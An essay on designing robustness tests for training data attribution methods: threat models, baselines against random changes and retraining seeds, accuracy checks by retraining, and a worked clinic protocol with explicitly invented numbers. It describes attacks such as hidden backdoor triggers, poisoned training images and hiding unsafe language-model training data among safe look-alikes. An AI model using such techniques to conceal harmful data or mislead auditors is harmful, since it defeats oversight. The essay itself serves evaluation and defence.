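Existing certificates don't cover most attacks on training data attribution, so evidence that a ranking is robust has to come from experiments. Researchers usually attack a ranking and measure how much it changes. This measurement alone doesn't show whether the ranking is accurate, since it may change because it correctly reflects a real change, or stay the same despite having been wrong before the attack.

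### Defining the attacker

A robustness test has to state its threat model, because a method might withstand attacks by a patient who can only edit a photograph and still fail against the company that trained the model. In their survey of attacks on explanations, Baniecki and Biecek describe a scheme that sorts attacks on training data by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

What a robustness test should measure depends on the attacker's goal. If a company pays data suppliers for each of their examples in the top k, a dishonest supplier wants more of its examples there, and reordering the thousands ranked below them doesn't change its payment. Someone who wants to hide one harmful training example only needs it to drop out of the examples shown.

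The attacker's knowledge affects how much a result proves. Keating and colleagues gave the company in their experiment no access to attribution scores, although they point out that a real company would at least see what it paid after each audit and could adapt. Payments fell anyway, which is strong evidence of a weakness. A failed attack would have been weak evidence of safety, because a better-informed attacker might have succeeded. To show that a method is robust, testers should assume the attacker knows everything a real one could learn.

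The attacker's budget sets limits, such as how much they may change a pixel, how many training examples they may change, or how far they may reduce the model's accuracy. Without a budget, a tester can't compare two attacks or tell whether anyone would notice them.

Keating and colleagues also call for tests in which nobody is malicious and authors, companies and users pursue their ordinary goals within the rules. A company that fine-tunes a model on licensed books to improve its product might unintentionally lower the authors' payments, so a payment system has to pass these tests too.

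### Comparing the attack with chance

An attack has to do more damage than random changes of the same size. If it doesn't, the test shows only that the explanation method is unstable. The comparison should also allow the same number of attempts. If the attacker tries 300 altered images and keeps the most damaging one, the tester should compare it with the most damaging of 300 random changes. Otherwise, even a useless search will look effective because it had more attempts.

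If the attack involves retraining, the tester also has to compare it with retraining without the attack, using new seeds. In K and Søgaard's experiment, a new initialisation alone replaced about three quarters of the top tenth of examples by influence score. If the attacker can choose which of ten models to release, the tester should compare that model with whichever of ten models trained without the attack best suits the attacker's aim.

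Retraining a model with new random seeds also helps to judge an attack on a test image, even though such an attack doesn't change the model's weights. If two honestly trained copies share only one of their top five training examples for the image, an attacker who replaces the other four has done little damage.

### Checking whether the true influences changed

Only retraining can show whether a changed explanation is wrong. The tester has to specify the kind of retraining, such as training from scratch without an author's book, and then compare its effects before and after the attack. There are four possible outcomes.

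| Explanation | True influences | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Success, if the explanation was accurate before | An invisible change to a photograph leaves its top five and their effects the same |
| Changed | Unchanged | Failure | A trainer doubles a spam filter's weights, and a different email ranks first |
| Unchanged | Changed | Failure | A hidden trigger makes poisoned images decide the prediction, but the explanation stays the same |
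| Changed | Changed | Success, if the new explanation matches the new influences | A sender deletes a word, and the training emails with that word stop mattering |

Baniecki and Biecek define the most common attack as a small change to an input that changes the explanation but not the prediction. That definition doesn't include true influences, so an attack can count as successful even if the new explanation is correct. A test that measured only stability would also give a perfect score to an explanation that stays the same while a disguising backdoor flips the prediction.

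A correct new explanation can still lead to an undeserved payment, but only a better payment rule can fix that.

Training noise will leave some cases undecided. The tester should count these separately, because if they counted as successes, using too few training runs would improve the result.

### Reporting accuracy alongside stability

A method that showed the same five training images for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. The Top-K Cardinality measure in quanda, an open-source toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, detects this by counting how many different training examples appear in the top k across many test inputs. For 100 inputs and k = 5, a method that always returned the same list would yield 5 different examples out of a possible 500.

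However, a slightly less crude method would do better on this measure. Suppose it picked five training images at random for each predicted label and always showed those. Its explanations would vary between labels, and no attack that preserved the label could change them, but they would still be meaningless.

Testers should therefore report an accuracy measure such as the LDS before and after the attack. For attacks on test inputs, the second measurement takes little compute. quanda's guide *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* recommends storing the outputs of the retrained models, because they are the same whichever attribution method is under test. The same models can also be used for an altered test image, so the tester only has to run them on it. If the attacker alters training data, the tester has to train a new set of models.

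A good LDS is still not enough, because it is measured by removing large random subsets of the training data, while a user may see only five examples. The tester should also remove those examples and retrain the model.

### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence that stops an old attack may fail against an attacker who knows about the defence. Baniecki and Biecek note that researchers often design attacks on predictions to bypass a particular defence, but had not yet explored this threat for explanations. In the experiment with averaged saliency maps, for example, the attacker targeted only one of the maps.

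The tester has to attack the defended method directly, whether the defence averages TRAK scores over several models or corrects for gradient length. If the defence includes a hard cutoff with no useful gradient, the attack needs a smooth substitute, like the one Sitawarin and Wagner used for nearest neighbours. Without one, the attack may fail only because the optimiser got stuck.

Averages can also hide serious damage. In the language model experiment by Keating and colleagues, the hardest-hit author lost a much larger share than the authors did as a group. The average is even less relevant when an attacker can choose the target. If only 5% of training examples are easy to promote, a supplier who can identify those examples will submit them.

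If a method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, the tester should also report the gradient of that loss and the estimated distance to the minimum. For deep networks, the tester should include the same figures from training runs with the same settings but without an attack.

### Whether anyone would decide differently

An attack on an explanation may not matter if it only replaces one picture of a sunflower with another. Vadillo and colleagues argue that people who design such attacks often overlook the explanation's purpose, the user's expertise and the consequences of the decision. For example, a specialist might notice that the training cases look nothing like the patient's scan, while a general practitioner might not.

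They also describe an attack that depends on the user being wrong. A doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker changes the model's output to agree with the doctor. Training cases that appear to support the wrong diagnosis could make that output even more convincing.

Some evidence suggests that manipulated explanations can mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek report a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 people gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly. The manipulated explanations deceived many of them, but they weren't lists of training examples, so the study can't show how often a false list would mislead someone.

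A similar experiment could show people either the original or the altered training examples and compare their decisions. When software uses the scores directly, the tester doesn't need volunteers and can instead report the change in payments, or retrain the next model in the pipeline and measure its errors, as Yadav and colleagues did for fairness.

### A worked protocol with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic uses a classifier trained on 10,000 skin photographs. For each diagnosis, it shows the five most helpful training images. An attacker knows the whole system and can change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They want to replace as many of the five images as possible without changing the diagnosis.

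The testers set their thresholds in advance. The LDS has to be at least 0.40 on both original and altered photographs. They also want 95% confidence that the attack can produce a false new explanation for fewer than 5% of photographs. Testing 60 photographs would be just enough if the attack succeeded on none of them. They choose to test 400, which allows the attack to succeed on up to 12.

The researchers count an explanation as changed if at least three of its five images drop out. They train nine more copies of the model for the comparison with new seeds.

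| Comparison | Average top-5 overlap | Photographs with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging of 300 random changes | 4.1 of 5 | 6% |
| Honest model with a new seed | 3.6 of 5 | 15% |
| Most damaging of 300 attack steps | 1.7 of 5 | 70% |

The attack clearly changed more explanations than chance would. It changed 280, so the testers have to find out how many of the new explanations are wrong. If it had changed 12 or fewer, the method would have met the threshold for false new explanations without further retraining.

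They pick 40 of the 280 photographs at random. For each one, they train 20 models without the training images that the attack pushed out of the top five, and 20 without the images that replaced them. If the explanation after the attack is right, removing the replacements should raise the loss on the altered photograph more than removing the images they replaced. They also use the same models to check which group matters more for the original photograph.

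Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two averages of 20 models then has a standard error of

0.04 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.013.

The testers treat any difference smaller than two standard errors, about 0.025, as inconclusive. To halve that threshold, they would need four times as many models.

For 24 of the 40 photographs, the images that left the top five matter more than their replacements both before and after the attack, so the explanation changed although the true order did not. For 6, the true order also reversed, and 10 are undecided. The attack produces a false new explanation for at least 60% of the 70% of photographs whose explanations changed, or about 42% of all photographs. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is between roughly 31 and 52%, so the method fails.

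To measure accuracy, the testers train five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. They also score a fixed list as a control.

| Method | Overlap under attack | LDS, original photographs | LDS, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method under test | 1.7 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Fixed list | 5 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fixed list is more stable than the method under test, but it isn't accurate enough. The method under test was accurate enough before the attack but not after it. The lower LDS could also reveal explanations that stayed the same when they should have changed. The 40 photographs can't reveal these because the testers picked only photographs whose explanations had changed.

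The protocol takes 9 + 1,600 + 500 = 2,109 training runs. If each run takes six minutes, the total is about 211 hours on one processor, which is feasible for a clinic's supplier. The protocol would cost about $21 million at $10,000 per run.

The last step is a trial with doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 10% to 20%, the testers need about 200 independent decisions with the original explanations and 200 with the altered ones.

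### Cheaper retraining for language models

For large language models, testers can save computation by replaying a single training run. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to test attribution scores on three language models, the largest with seven billion parameters. They trained each model further on 512 short text sequences, then repeated the same run 50 times, each time leaving out a different sequence, and measured the change in loss on 64 validation sequences.

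The replay avoids the noise from new seeds, so one run per removed sequence is enough. AdamW-influence is a method that follows an example's effect through the training steps. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for MAGIC.

Replaying a training run gives an answer only about that run, so it would not expose a company that had trained several models and released the most convenient one. Testers would still need honestly conducted runs with other seeds to detect that.

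### How the earlier studies compare

The table shows how studies of attribution scores handled the main requirements. It leaves out studies of prototypes, since a prototype isn't a prediction about retraining.

| Study | Attacker | Comparison with chance | True influence | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Alters the test image | Random pixel noise | Not checked | Change in ranking |
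| Basu and colleagues | None | Little repetition | Checked by retraining | Agreement with retraining |
| K and Søgaard | None | New seeds, data orders and batch sizes | Checked by retraining | Repeatability, finding planted poison |
| Yadav and colleagues | Chooses a different model | A simpler attack | Unchanged, because the data stay the same | Ranking, fairness of the next model |
| Wang and Deng | Alters their own training data | Random noise in three of five settings | Partly, through Data Shapley | Share of payments |
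| Do and colleagues | Alters their own training data | Averages over 100 models | Checked by retraining | Memorization score |
| Gao and colleagues | Adds synthetic data | No variation between runs reported | Partly, by leaving out participants' updates | Share of credit |
| Keating and colleagues | Trains the model further | No error bars | Not checked | Share of payments |
| Li and colleagues | Shifts the training data slightly | Not needed for a proof | Not covered, because the features stay fixed | Share of certified pairs |

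The studies that checked accuracy most thoroughly did not include an attacker, and most of those that did include one did not retrain the model to check the true influences. Do and colleagues included an attacker and retrained the model, but they tested a score that describes an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. None of the studies tested whether people would make different decisions.

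Few studies attacked a defended method, though Hoffmann and colleagues did so for prototype networks and Gao and colleagues for federated learning.

### What benchmarks and toolkits test

The main public benchmarks measure whether attribution methods are accurate or useful, but none includes an attacker who tries to change the scores.

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers three tests: agreement with leave-one-out retraining, the LDS, and finding mislabelled data. The library includes 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two small classifiers and, for each of its settings, 100 models trained on random halves of the data. In the paper's tests, influence functions predicted leave-one-out effects well for logistic regression, but no method predicted them well for a three-layer network. A robustness test that used only logistic regression would therefore start from unusually accurate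 scores.

*quanda*, the toolkit by Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), has a wider range of tests. In the test closest to an attack, a model trains on ordinary images and a planted group, such as handwritten zeros among small photographs. The attribution method should rank the planted images highly when the model classifies another zero. But the test doesn't alter the planted images to lower their scores, as a real attacker might. The 2024 version also explained only one trained model at a time, so it didn't measure variation between seeds.

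*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution on language models with three tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe training examples, and tracing facts. It avoids the LDS because that score requires retraining hundreds of models.

Their test for unsafe data shows how easily similar examples can cause errors in these methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked them all by attribution scores from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Then they added safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.01 or less for a random order.

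| Method | Without similar safe examples | With similar safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Similarity of internal features | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Someone who wanted to hide unsafe data could exploit this by adding many safe look-alikes, which would seem to improve the dataset. Jiao and colleagues did not choose their examples to lower the scores as much as possible, so a deliberate attack might lower them further.

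Developers could build on existing work to add attackers to these benchmarks. Wang and Deng published the code for the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, and several members of their team also worked on *dattri*. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC and two other recent methods, which would make those methods easier to attack. For attacks on test inputs, testers could reuse the retrained models that *dattri* and quanda already share. Attacks on training data would need a new set of models for every altered dataset, which is probably the largest practical obstacle to a standard test.
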